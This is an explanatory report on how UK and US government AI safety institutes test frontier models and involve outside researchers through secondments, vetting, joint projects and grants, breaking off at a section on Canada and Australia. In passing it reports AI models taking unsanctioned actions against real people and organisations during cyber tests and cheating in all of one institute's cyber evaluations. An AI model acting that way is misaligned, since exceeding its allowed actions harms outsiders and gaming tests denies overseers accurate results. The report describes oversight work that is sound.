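# How government AI safety institutes work with universities and civil society, and how confidential testing limits that work

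## What the institutes do and why they need outside researchers

An AI safety institute is a state-funded body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The UK opened the first one in 2023. The AI Security Institute's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* counts ten such bodies in an international network a year later. They mainly study frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and try to test them before public release, which is called pre-deployment testing. Most of the institutes can't require a company to share a model, so they rely on companies agreeing to give them access.

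Few governments employ enough people who understand both AI and a field such as virology or power grid defence. The institutes therefore seek help from outside researchers, meaning academics and nonprofit staff who work for neither the institute nor the developer. Company secrecy, security vetting and classification often keep these researchers from taking part.

### Names, money and staff

The British government set up a taskforce on frontier models in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. On 14 February 2025 it renamed it the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation AISI. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, told a committee of MPs that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI still describes itself as part of the Department for Science,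 Innovation and Technology (DSIT), although Computer Weekly has reported that the government of Andy Burnham, prime minister since 2026, is scrapping the department.

The American institute has had three names. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (Nextgov, *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*, 2025). In late September 2026, President Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (Leong, *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence*, 2026), and the centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its duties have barely changed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*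 lists them in almost the same words as the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, which announced the 2025 change, but with "SI" in place of "AI". This report uses "CAISI" for the American body under any of its names.

Other governments created new bodies or gave the job to existing ones. CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a think-tank survey from 2024, reports that Japan placed its institute in an IT promotion agency, Singapore adapted a digital trust centre founded in 2022, and France paired its computer science institute, Inria, with a metrology laboratory. The EU gave the role to its AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act and was the only body in the survey with regulatory powers. Canada set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for its institute.

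The institutes' budgets and staff differ a great deal. A November 2026 Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's annual budget, which implies roughly $80 million (£60 million) for AISI. CFG reported the same $10 million for the American institute in 2024/25, so its allocation has not grown even as AI models have advanced. In October 2026, the UK promised AISI an additional £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). That is about two years' spending at the rate implied by AP's figures.

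AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. In its 2025–26 annual report, DSIT reported that AISI had more than 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 models. CAISI gives no headcount on its page. AP called it "tiny", reported departures, and noted that the head of NIST is also CAISI's acting director.

*AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, says that besides testing, the institutes do foundational research and pass information between governments, companies, academics and the public. Advising ministers is part of this exchange of information. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that in November 2026 AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work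 on more powerful systems.

### One test, from the model's arrival to the report

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) in October 2024, describes the steps in an AISI test at that time. AISI called parts of the process an ideal it was still working towards, and it has since tightened its security, but the steps are still a useful guide to where outside researchers might fit in.

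Much of the institutes' work happens before they receive a model to test, starting with choosing what to study. In 2024, AISI's priorities were AI's potential to help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, AI systems acting on their own, effects on individuals and society, and the strength of developers' safeguards. For each danger, staff write a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm, such as how coding skill could contribute to an attack on critical infrastructure. An outside biologist or network engineer can identify which steps would stop an amateur. But detailed risk modelling often needs highly sensitive information about threat actors, according to AISI, so these experts may have to advise without seeing all of it.

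AISI staff then build the test. For open-ended questions, domain experts write marking guides, a language model marks the answers, and staff check its marks against those of human experts. For hacking, AISI often uses "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model must find a piece of text hidden in a target computer system. Staff also measure how people or existing models do on the same tasks, since a raw score means little alone. They write up the method and draft the report before they connect the new model, and research directors and external advisers comment. AISI calls this preregistration, after the scientific practice of recording a method before seeing the data.

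Outsiders can most easily help with designing tests, because they can write good questions and try them on public models without access to the secret one. The AI Security Institute (AISI) offered a bounty for new tests in November 2024, one of many openings listed in its *Updates on AISI's work*. In the US, NIST is taking public comments until February 2027 on CAISI's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using a model.

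When a model arrives for testing, AISI asks for two versions: the one the public will get and a "helpful only" version that lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It also asks to be able to switch safeguards off and to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Without this access, a test may measure the model's refusals and miss its abilities. Staff first run automated tests, which take one to two weeks including checks and reporting. If those show a worrying jump in ability, specialists probe the model by hand for another week or two. A serious concern leads to several weeks of attacks on the model by experts, and perhaps a trial comparing people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine.

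Outside experts could do much of that manual probing, but a researcher whose paperwork takes a month will miss the automated tests and perhaps the launch. AISI also has a newer reason to be cautious about outside testing. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026), AISI disclosed in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during its cyber tests, and it changed its protocols as a result. If a government laboratory with security specialists can lose control of an exercise, it has reason to keep the riskiest ones off university networks.

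The institutes may need outside researchers most for checking results, because test scores are easier to get wrong than they look. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It has also found that an AI agent's measured ability changes when the limit on how much computing it may use is raised. A second team could catch such errors, but it would need the prompts, the settings and the transcripts of what the model did, and those records contain much of the sensitive material.

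The developer is among the first to see AISI's findings, which AISI aims to deliver before a model's release so that the company can act on them. Government readers also get the findings, and the public may see a version later or not at all. In late 2024, AISI and its American counterpart published joint pre-deployment reports on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In July 2026, they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places that test after the model's launch but before the planned release of its weights, the numbers that let anyone run a copy. CAISI, the American institute, has since stopped publishing its research, according to AP, though NIST still issues draft guidance.

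### Three kinds of confidential material

"Confidential" covers three quite different things here, and an arrangement that deals with one of them may do nothing for the others.

Company trade secrets include the unreleased model, the design of its safeguards and the developer's own test results. To keep these from rivals, only people the company has agreed to may see them, a restriction that is most awkward for academics who also consult for a competitor. Seniority in government does not give someone access. At AISI, each testing group has a list naming the members who need the information for their work, and staff use separate code names for the company and the test. Some of this secrecy ends when the model launches, because its existence and abilities are then public.

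A finding that would help an attacker, such as a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, becomes more dangerous when the model launches, because anybody can then try it. Secrecy here is meant to protect the public, so the finding should be kept from anyone who might misuse it or pass it on carelessly, whoever employs them. Fixing the weakness can end the need for secrecy. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes how the institute's researchers found weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems and worked with the companies to strengthen them. Researchers can often publish a general account of the method while keeping the working example private.

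Governments restrict classified information by law to people who have passed security vetting and need it for their work, to protect intelligence sources or knowledge about weapons and adversaries. Neither a company's consent nor a software fix can lift the restriction. It may even exclude the developer. In 2024, AISI was still working out how to tell a company about findings that touched on national security. *AI Safety Institutes* notes that only authorised government bodies may carry out certain tests of this kind. CAISI's official role is to lead "unclassified evaluations" while coordinating with the defence and intelligence agencies. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a newsletter article, describes a group under CAISI's oversight, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), that brings several agencies into the work. Because CAISI's role is to lead unclassified evaluations, much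 of its work should, on paper, be open to a professor without a clearance, provided the company agrees.

The three kinds of secrecy overlap in practice. Suppose testers find a prompt that makes an unreleased model explain a difficult step in producing a nerve agent, and intelligence reports describe a group stuck at that step. The model is the company's secret, the prompt would help an attacker, and the intelligence is classified. A signed agreement with the company would let an outside researcher see the model, but not the prompt or the intelligence needed to understand what the result means.

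The institute also needs to keep its own test questions secret. If a developer learns them, it can train on them, deliberately or by accident, which makes later scores unreliable. AISI therefore wants guarantees that companies will not log its tests, and it does not reveal its full method to them. An outside researcher who published every question for the sake of openness would let any developer train on them.

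### What each side wants

The most obvious reason institutes work with outside researchers is that they need expertise their own staff lack. Even AISI, the best-funded body in CFG's survey, paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about the automation of their own work. It also studied the poisoning of training data with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. An institute with $10 million a year can employ far fewer specialists than AISI, and it competes for them with some of the richest companies in the world.

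Independence is harder to secure. AISI argues that outside testing of companies carries weight because the tester has no conflict of interest. The same argument applies to AISI, which relies on the goodwill of the companies it tests and on ministers who want an AI industry. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords in June 2026 that AISI had seen Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, then immediately citing £1.6 billion of investment in the UK's own AI capabilities. Two former officials told AP that CAISI's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry, while others think the closeness might bring more money.

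Parliamentary scrutiny does not fully fill the gap. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director that MPs had waited almost two months for a reply to their meeting request. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), the committee's later report, called AISI's work invaluable but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. Outside scientists able to repeat a test could at least make such a disagreement public and say which side had the better evidence.

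Some of the knowledge the institutes need is held by people outside the laboratory. A nurse or a welfare adviser may know how a wrong answer reaches a patient or a claimant, which even a well-designed hacking exercise will not reveal. *Safety first?*, a 2024 critique by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research nonprofit, argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide proper assurance that AI systems are safe. It called for tests in specific settings, run with each sector's regulators, and for legal powers to replace voluntary access.

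Outside researchers also need enough access to do serious work. They can study what ordinary users encounter with the public version of a model, but AISI's staff consider the helpful-only version and fine-tuning necessary for a high-quality test. Some questions require access to the model's internal workings, which companies guard even more closely. Researchers need computing power too. AISI advertises "substantial funding and computing resources" to recruits, and its finding about computing limits means that a university team that runs out of money for computing may underestimate a model.

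Outside researchers also need freedom to publish. Their academic careers depend on it, and so does much of their value to the institute, since researchers who may report only favorable findings are hardly independent. But a company whose secrets are published can refuse to provide its next model, and outside the EU the institute usually has no legal power to require it.

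## Secondments, temporary posts and security vetting

An outside researcher can get closer to an institute's confidential work by joining it temporarily, usually on secondment, which means working for the institute while remaining employed by another organisation. A secondee can use the institute's computers and, in some roles, test unreleased models. In exchange, the secondee accepts government secrecy rules and gives the institute some say over what they publish.

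### Secondments and fellowships in the UK

AISI has offered temporary posts from early on. In 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it advertised a post of 12 to 24 months, full or part time, for secondees and civil servants on loan from other departments. The salary was £85,000 to £135,000, more than many academics earn.

Academics seconded to AISI do varied work, which doesn't necessarily bring them near the most secret material. In 2024, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) announced that Shahar Avin would join AISI on secondment to lead a new grant programme. Asiya Khan of the University of Plymouth joined a government team on AI risk part time, and a reorganisation then moved the post into AISI. In DSIT's brochure for its 2026–27 fellowship, Khan says the job included developing ways to measure harm from AI and leading projects with outside consultants.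 Neither post, as described, involved testing unreleased models.

The DSIT fellowship is a 12-month part-time secondment. Applicants need an employment contract and a tie to one of nine partner bodies, such as the Royal Society or the trade association techUK. The home employer keeps paying the fellow, and DSIT reimburses it up to the civil service rate for an equivalent job. C2D3's *Open Source AI Fellowship Call 2025* describes a similar scheme that reimbursed up to £85,000 a year. Employers who pay more than these limits have to cover the difference. This is a cost for a university, and it creates a conflict of interest if the employer is an AI company, because the company would be paying part of the salary of someone working inside government. The fellowship is also of limited use to people who want to work at AISI. None of the eight AI placements that DSIT (2026) listed for the 2026–27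 round is at AISI, although two of the fellows would work with it.

UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, publishes a model contract for academics who spend time in a government department (UKRI 2026). AISI's agreements may differ, but the contract gives a good idea of the legal terms a secondee can expect. The fellow spends three months preparing at the university, 12 months in the department and three months back at the university sharing what they learned. The university employs the fellow throughout, and the department pays nothing. According to UKRI's *Sector transition*, a standard fellowship can cost up to £180,000, of which UKRI pays 80%, so the university has to find up to £36,000.

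Ownership depends on what the fellow produces. Work done for the department belongs to the Crown, and the fellow can't publish it unless the government releases it under an open licence. The university owns any book, article or blog post that the fellow writes alone from the experience, and it shares ownership of anything the fellow writes jointly with the department. The university also owns the models and methods the fellow creates during the fellowship, though it must let the department use them. A fellow who invented a better way to compare two models' test scores could therefore keep using it at the university, but the department's report on the scores would belong to the Crown.

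A fellow who owns an article must still agree a process for publication with their manager in the department before publishing it. UKRI sets no deadline for this agreement, so a cautious manager could hold up a paper for months without formally refusing it. Fellows may not use confidential information in any publication without written permission, even after they leave. They are also subject to the Official Secrets Act 1989, which makes some disclosures of government information a crime.

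When the fellowship ends, the fellow returns the department's documents and deletes any electronic copies. The department may not try to recruit the fellow for the next six months, although the fellow can answer an open job advert. This gives the university some protection against losing a good researcher it has lent out.

The British Academy's *Innovation Fellowships Scheme 2024-25, Route B* offered early- and mid-career researchers in the humanities and social sciences 12 months with AISI. Suggested questions included how to tell whether an AI system caused a particular harm, and what trade-offs the public would accept between blocking harmful output and allowing useful abilities. The Academy encouraged academic papers, but fellows had to discuss them with the department before writing them up. This comes earlier than a normal check for secrets, which needs only a finished draft, and gives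 officials a chance to discourage an awkward paper before it is written. The Academy's *Innovation Fellowships* list of 2025 awards includes one of £106,704 to the University of Nottingham, with AISI as the named partner.

### Joint appointments and consultancy

A senior academic may prefer to divide the week between a university and an institute. Each employer pays for its share of the person's time, and its contract covers the work done for it. Yarin Gal and Christopher Summerfield, both Oxford professors, have served as research directors at AISI. Gal has since left, according to AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

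Splitting the week lets a professor keep a research group going, but it's harder to keep what they learn at the institute separate from their university work. The contracts can settle who owns a paper, but they can't do much about this problem. Suppose a professor learns at the institute on Tuesday that a certain kind of prompt defeats an unreleased model, and on Thursday a student proposes a project on the same kind of prompt. Encouraging the project may let confidential knowledge influence it, but if the professor discourages it without giving a reason, the student loses a good idea.

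Consultancy suits shorter jobs, such as commenting on a test design or spending a few weeks attacking a model's safeguards. The institute pays a fee, and the consultant has no employer to return to. Under UK copyright law, a contractor owns what they write unless they sign the rights away, so a government client will normally want the contract to assign those rights to it. AISI mentions both consulting contracts and secondments. DSIT distinguishes between the two in its fellowship, which is closed to consultants who own their company and pay themselves in dividends.

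### The American routes

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets a US federal agency borrow staff from universities, state and local governments and some nonprofits. A posting can last up to two years and be extended by up to two more. An academic on a posting either stays on the university's payroll or takes a temporary federal appointment, and the two employers negotiate who pays. A written agreement for each posting sets out the duties and pay, and is a good place to settle who owns the results. The academic must follow federal ethics rules during the posting and returns to the university afterwards.

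These terms could suit CAISI's small budget because a university can agree to pay part of the cost. The Act doesn't cover staff of for-profit companies, so an engineer at an AI developer can't join CAISI under it while staying on the developer's payroll.

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, also hosts guest researchers, who work in its laboratories under an agreement but don't become federal employees. Their home institution or another funder normally pays them. NIST has long accepted foreign scientists as guests, subject to security checks. Guest status doesn't give a researcher the right to see classified information or a company's model.

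### Vetting levels, nationality and residence

Security vetting is the background check a government requires before a person may see protected information. Britain has several levels. The lowest, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard, is an ordinary pre-employment check of identity, right to work, job history and criminal record. The higher levels draw on more sources, including security service records and, for the top level, a long interview. The residence periods below are those AISI describes as usual for applicants.

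| Level | Main use | Recent UK residence usually needed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard | General government work | No period given |
| Counter Terrorism Check | Work near public figures, sensitive sites or information useful to terrorists | 2 years or more |
| Security Clearance | Regular access to Secret material | 2 years or more |
| Developed Vetting | Regular, unsupervised access to Top Secret material | 10 years or more |

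AISI's requirements vary by role, and some roles need no national security vetting. The residence periods exist because investigators need records they can check, and these may be hard to get from another country. A long career abroad therefore does little to help an applicant, even if their record is clean.

Under a separate nationality rule, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles, and it sponsors their visas. For other roles, applicants must meet the civil service rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain or EU settled status. An Australian could take a policy job there, but an American without settled status generally couldn't. The rule is stricter for policy staff than for the engineers who handle the models, probably because good engineers are hard to find.

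A secondment can sometimes avoid the nationality rule, since the secondee doesn't become a permanent civil servant. The No10 Innovation Fellowship, a scheme for technologists in the prime minister's office, invites people who don't meet the rule to ask about a secondment from their current employer. The British Academy's fellowship at AISI had no nationality requirement. Vetting is harder to avoid. The Academy required only the baseline check but preferred candidates who could pass a Counter Terrorism Check, which disadvantaged recent arrivals even though they were eligible.

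Researchers can get clearance only if the host sponsors them, so a nonprofit critic whom no department wants to invite can't get it. Under UKRI's model contract, a fellow who loses clearance immediately loses the fellowship. In addition to the baseline check, fellows at DSIT go through a social media check, which may put off academics who criticise government policy online.

Some research jobs outside government have the same requirements. The Alan Turing Institute advertised a 12-month research software post, paying £45,505 to £51,241, that required applicants to be eligible for Security Clearance. Someone who hadn't lived in the UK long enough for a vetted job at AISI would probably have been ineligible for this post too.

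AISI gives no waiting times for checks on its careers page, but DSIT's fellowship timetable is a rough guide. Applications closed on 6 May 2026, and placements were to start in the autumn once fellows had passed their checks, so selection and checks together were expected to take about four months or more. At that pace, an institute that wants outside help testing a new model needs a group of people it has already vetted. UKRI's three-month preparation phase could cover some of the wait, because the fellow can work at the university during the checks.

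In the United States, the clearance levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, and the government normally grants them only to citizens. A foreign expert with rare skills can get limited access to some classified material, but not to Top Secret information. A green card holder who has lived in California for 20 years is therefore in a worse position to get a US clearance than a foreigner who has lived in London for three years is to get a British one. The citizenship rule matters less for CAISI's own unclassified evaluations than for its joint work with defence and intelligence agencies.

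### A newcomer who wants six months at AISI

Suppose a Brazilian postdoctoral researcher in machine learning moved to London last month. She has a two-year university contract and wants to spend six months at AISI.

Her job helps because a secondment requires a UK employer to lend her and a contract that outlasts the posting. Her university would have to confirm that her visa covers work in a government office. None of the standard schemes fits her. DSIT's fellowship lasts a year and is for people in mid-career or later, UKRI's lasts 18 months, and the British Academy's was for the humanities and social sciences. AISI and her university would therefore have to write an agreement just for her.

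As a Brazilian, she could take a technical role but would fail the nationality rule for most others. An Indian colleague who arrived at the same time would meet that rule as a Commonwealth citizen. Neither would have the two years' residence that AISI says is "usually" needed for a Counter Terrorism Check or Security Clearance. That wording allows for exceptions, but she would be unwise to count on one.

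She could still take roles that need only the baseline check or no vetting. There she could write test questions and marking guides, try them on public models, study how much a score changes when a model gets more computing time, and work on the theory of how to keep advanced systems under control. She could also publish much of this work if AISI agreed. She couldn't read intelligence about groups seeking weapons, or help write risk models that depend on it. She also couldn't take roles that require Security Clearance, which include some engineering jobs that involve no weapons research.

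Unreleased models fall in between, since they are usually company secrets but not classified. To work on one, she would need a role whose vetting level she could meet, a place on the list of people working on that test, and terms with the company that allowed her to take part. If the agreement and the checks took four months, she would use up a sixth of her university contract before she started. She might do better to begin with open work and ask again when she has been in the country for two years.

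### Splitting time between secret and open work

British mathematicians have had a formal way to combine classified and academic work since 2005, when the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the University of Bristol set up the Heilbronn Institute for Mathematical Research. Its research fellows spend half their time on classified government problems, which requires high-level vetting, and half on mathematics of their own choosing. They can publish their own research in the usual way, which lets them build the record they need for their next university job.

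An AI safety institute could copy this by having a fellow spend half the week on confidential testing and half on research with public models. The two halves would be harder to keep apart than at Heilbronn, though. A number theorist's published theorem may have nothing to do with the codes GCHQ is working on. An AI researcher might spend Monday on a secret model and Thursday on its public predecessor, which could share the same weakness. Even a paper's topic could then reveal confidential information. The institute could reduce the risk by assigning the fellow confidential testing for, say, biological weapons risks and open research on how models explain their answers.

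Britain's intelligence agencies also fund postdoctoral fellows who do unclassified research at universities. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which runs the scheme, requires only a basic security check based on the fellow's name, date of birth, nationality and address, and the host university arranges any work permit. A newly arrived Brazilian researcher might pass that check. The fellowship would give her money and a link to the agencies, but no access to their secrets.

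### Moving between institutes, companies and nonprofits

Many of the people who run AISI came from the companies it tests. In June 2026 AISI reported that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, had led a governance team at OpenAI, and that its chief scientist and a research director had led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford between them. Its interim director came from GCHQ. Henry de Zoete, appointed permanent director in August, is a government adviser who founded a technology company, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

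Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, has worked in all three settings. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving describes leaving DeepMind in December 2023 to join AISI, starting there in April 2024, and later deciding to move back to California for family reasons. At the time of leaving DeepMind, Irving expected to give up technical research for policy advice, believing that the best safety research needed a company's models and computing power, but now calls that "a bad take". Some work needs full access to the newest systems, but Irving thinks company researchers have concentrated on a narrow range of approaches and left others untried.

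Irving then co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. It first launched as Sequent, and its founders come from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a research group that uses mathematics to study how neural networks learn. They want 40 to 80 staff within two years and $100 million to $150 million in initial funding, which is more than AISI's yearly budget. They chose independence partly because they "might need to yell", and raising the alarm would be easier from outside a company.

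The founders are independent but still have to deal with secrecy. They expect companies to withhold their newest models from outside groups that lack good security, which is one reason they give for building a single large organisation that can spread the cost of security. A small university group that can't afford it may have to work on older models. The founders plan to publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could help someone do harm.

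The move is partly a loss for AISI. Its chief scientist and two colleagues left to help found Resolution, and more of the alignment team were to follow. Resolution's founders admit that they may worsen a shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as everyone else. Irving planned to stay on as an adviser, so AISI would keep some of his expertise. But AISI funds outside research, and an adviser who runs an organisation that might apply should have no part in choosing who gets the money.

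People also take their testing experience to organisations that don't test models. Tom Reed worked mostly on pre-deployment testing at AISI, then moved to the policy think tank GovAI, and now hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. Former testers can explain to the public how testing works and spot weak claims about a model's safety. But they can't back up their criticism with confidential results, so listeners have to take some of it on trust.

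### Conflicts of interest and the Burns case

A tester who used to work for a company may own its shares, hope to return, or believe in its methods. Some people leave on bad terms and are biased against the company. Academics can have conflicts too, because companies fund their laboratories and hire their students. Under UKRI's contract, fellows declare their interests before they start, and everyone involved must report any new conflict in writing. If the conflict can't be managed, the university or the department can end the posting at once.

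Refusing to hire anyone from industry would be simpler, but it would shut out many of the people who know how companies train and protect their models. An institute can require most staff to sell shares and can keep them off tests of their former employers. This works less well for a director, who has to sign off everything.

Holding two jobs at once is harder to defend than moving from one to the other. Matt Clifford was chair of ARIA, a British government research agency, when he joined Anthropic as its head of international affairs in September 2026. A government department had reviewed the overlap and approved measures to manage it. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that he announced his resignation from ARIA five days after taking the job, under pressure from Parliament. Parliament then asked to see the department's assessments. If the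 department had published them at the start, MPs could at least have judged whether the safeguards were adequate.

Collin Burns, who had also worked at OpenAI, had already left Anthropic when the US Commerce Department picked him to lead CAISI in April 2026. Accounts differ on whether he started the job. In a letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026), Congressman Ro Khanna wrote that the administration ousted Burns four days into the job. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still in the hiring process when the department instead chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department science official. A Commerce official thanked Burns and said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction.

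MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* relays a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. The conflict of interest was real, since a director barred from tests of both Anthropic and OpenAI would have missed much of CAISI's most important work. But his career was publicly known, and a routine declaration of interests would have raised the matter before anyone offered him the post. The timing also suggests a political motive, because Anthropic had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology and the defence secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk. MeriTalk's summary of the Post report mentions Anthropic but not OpenAI, although the conflict of interest would have been much the same.

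Fall left after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation in July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and CAISI still had no permanent director in November. Academics have good reason to hesitate before giving up a secure post to work there. A secondment is less risky, because a researcher whom the government drops after four days still has a job at the university.

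## Grants and joint research projects

Researchers who can't get clearance, or don't want to leave a university job, can still work with an institute from outside. AISI has run joint projects, in which its staff do some of the research, and has given grants to people who do the research themselves. These outside researchers face fewer rules than secondees but see much less.

### Joint projects with academics

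AISI set up its academic engagement programme when it was still called the AI Safety Institute. According to the institute's *Academic Engagement*, academics applied with a CV, a list of publications and a 500-word outline of their idea. AISI's researchers then reworked the question with the applicant until it interested both sides. Projects usually took four to six months. AISI could contribute anything from expert advice to hands-on work, and in some cases money or computing power.

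AISI promised to make the results public, for example as joint conference papers, open-source code or public datasets. That suits academics, but a project then can't depend on anything a company or government wants to keep secret. The early projects fit this limit. Sergey Levine at the University of California, Berkeley, worked on reducing deception in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. Zico Kolter at Carnegie Mellon University studied "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model after training, and AISI surveyed the same field with Oxford. A professor can test an unlearning method on a public model, using harmless facts in place of weapons knowledge, without seeing anything confidential.

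The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s academic engagement programme ran workshops that produced "problem books", lists of research questions for others to take up. The programme may have ended. Its invitation was still online in November 2025, but by October 2026 the menu on AISI's website listed grants but not the programme. AISI may have moved academic engagement into its grant schemes, since it offered Challenge Fund applicants the same benefits in almost the same words.

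### Systemic safety grants and the Challenge Fund

AISI has run three grant schemes, each open to different applicants.

| Scheme | Opened | Money announced | Size of award | Who could apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic AI Safety Grants | May 2024 | Up to £8.5 million | Up to £200,000 | UK-based researchers at universities, businesses, civil society groups or public bodies |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | £50,000 to £200,000 | Universities and nonprofits worldwide |
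| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £15 million, later £27 million | £50,000 to £1 million | Universities, nonprofits and companies worldwide |

The systemic grants funded research on the effects of using AI in places such as hospitals, banks and transport networks. *Strengthening AI Resilience*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports more than 300 applications. Over 150 outside reviewers cut these to 82, and an expert panel chaired by the chief technology officer of NCC Group, a security company, assessed the shortlist. AISI then chose 20 to fund, fewer than 7% of the applications.

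The winners studied questions that institute staff would struggle to answer from a testing laboratory. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham set out to develop ways of investigating AI incidents and learning from them. The company Newtons Tree looked at the oversight of language models in clinics, and the Health and Safety Executive's research centre at AI on high-hazard sites. These grants are the closest AISI's funding has come to the testing in specific settings that the Ada Lovelace Institute had called for.

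Civil society organisations benefited less from grants than the eligibility rules allowed. The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024) invited proposals from them as well as from universities, but 17 of the 20 winning teams included a university. The other three came from the Alan Turing Institute, Newtons Tree and the Health and Safety Executive. No trade union or patients' group led a project, although some of the money paid for AI risk training for union workers.

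Twenty awards of £200,000 come to £4 million, less than half of the £8.5 million the government had pledged, according to Computer Weekly. C2D3's *AI Safety Institute*, a notice to Cambridge researchers, mentions plans for further rounds with "more substantial awards". But AISI's next two schemes were about security and alignment, which left less room for researchers studying nurses or benefit claimants.

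Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported that the second scheme, the Challenge Fund, was worth £5 million, enough for 25 projects at the maximum award. The fund covered topics such as cyber-attacks and attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Grants* describes a two-stage application process. AISI matched each applicant who passed the first stage with a "research sponsor", an AISI researcher who spent about two weeks helping to improve the proposal. AISI then made its decision within four weeks of receiving the final version.

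In March 2025, DSIT (2025) said it would announce the successful projects within 12 weeks. That period ended in late May, but AISI was still advertising a webinar for applicants on 12 June and inviting people to apply again. This would have caused problems for any researcher who had planned a job or a term's teaching around the original date.

### The Alignment Project

AISI's largest scheme funds alignment research with money from governments, companies and charities. *The Alignment Project*, the AI Security Institute's official grant notice, reports that the scheme had £15 million at its launch in July 2025.

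The first-stage application was short, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the expected results and 200 on the budget. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101, and the funders backed 60. The success rate was therefore at most 7.5%, about the same as for the systemic grants. But 59% of those who wrote a full application were funded, compared with 24% of those on the systemic shortlist, so a smaller share spent weeks on a detailed proposal that failed. The disadvantage is that most applicants were rejected on the basis of a few pages, and the institute's timetable allowed only a week to read all the applications.

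The winners were in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Many came from fields outside AI. The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI systems, including cases where designers deliberately make a system forget things. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model the training will produce.

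New donors added £12 million by February 2026, bringing the fund to £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money and about 21% of the total. Spread across 60 projects, £27 million averages £450,000 per project, so OpenAI's contribution would cover about 12 projects.

That average depends on how much of the money the funders have spent. In February 2026 AISI and the government described the £27 million as "available" for alignment research. AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the scheme's website, later said the first round had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. If the funders had spent only the original £15 million on the 60 projects, the average would be £250,000. The higher average is more likely, because OpenAI said its money would pay for extra projects in the current round.

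In February AISI and the government both promised a second round of the scheme in summer 2026. The scheme's website now says, without giving a reason, that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though AISI expects to run other academic grants. If the first round used up the £27 million, a second would have needed new donations. AISI may also have been short of staff, since its alignment team offered grantees advice throughout their projects and several of the team's members have left for Resolution. The extra £120 million that the government promised AISI in October 2026 could pay for another scheme, but unsuccessful applicants who spent the spring improving their proposals have had no second round to enter.

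### What Canada and Australia contributed

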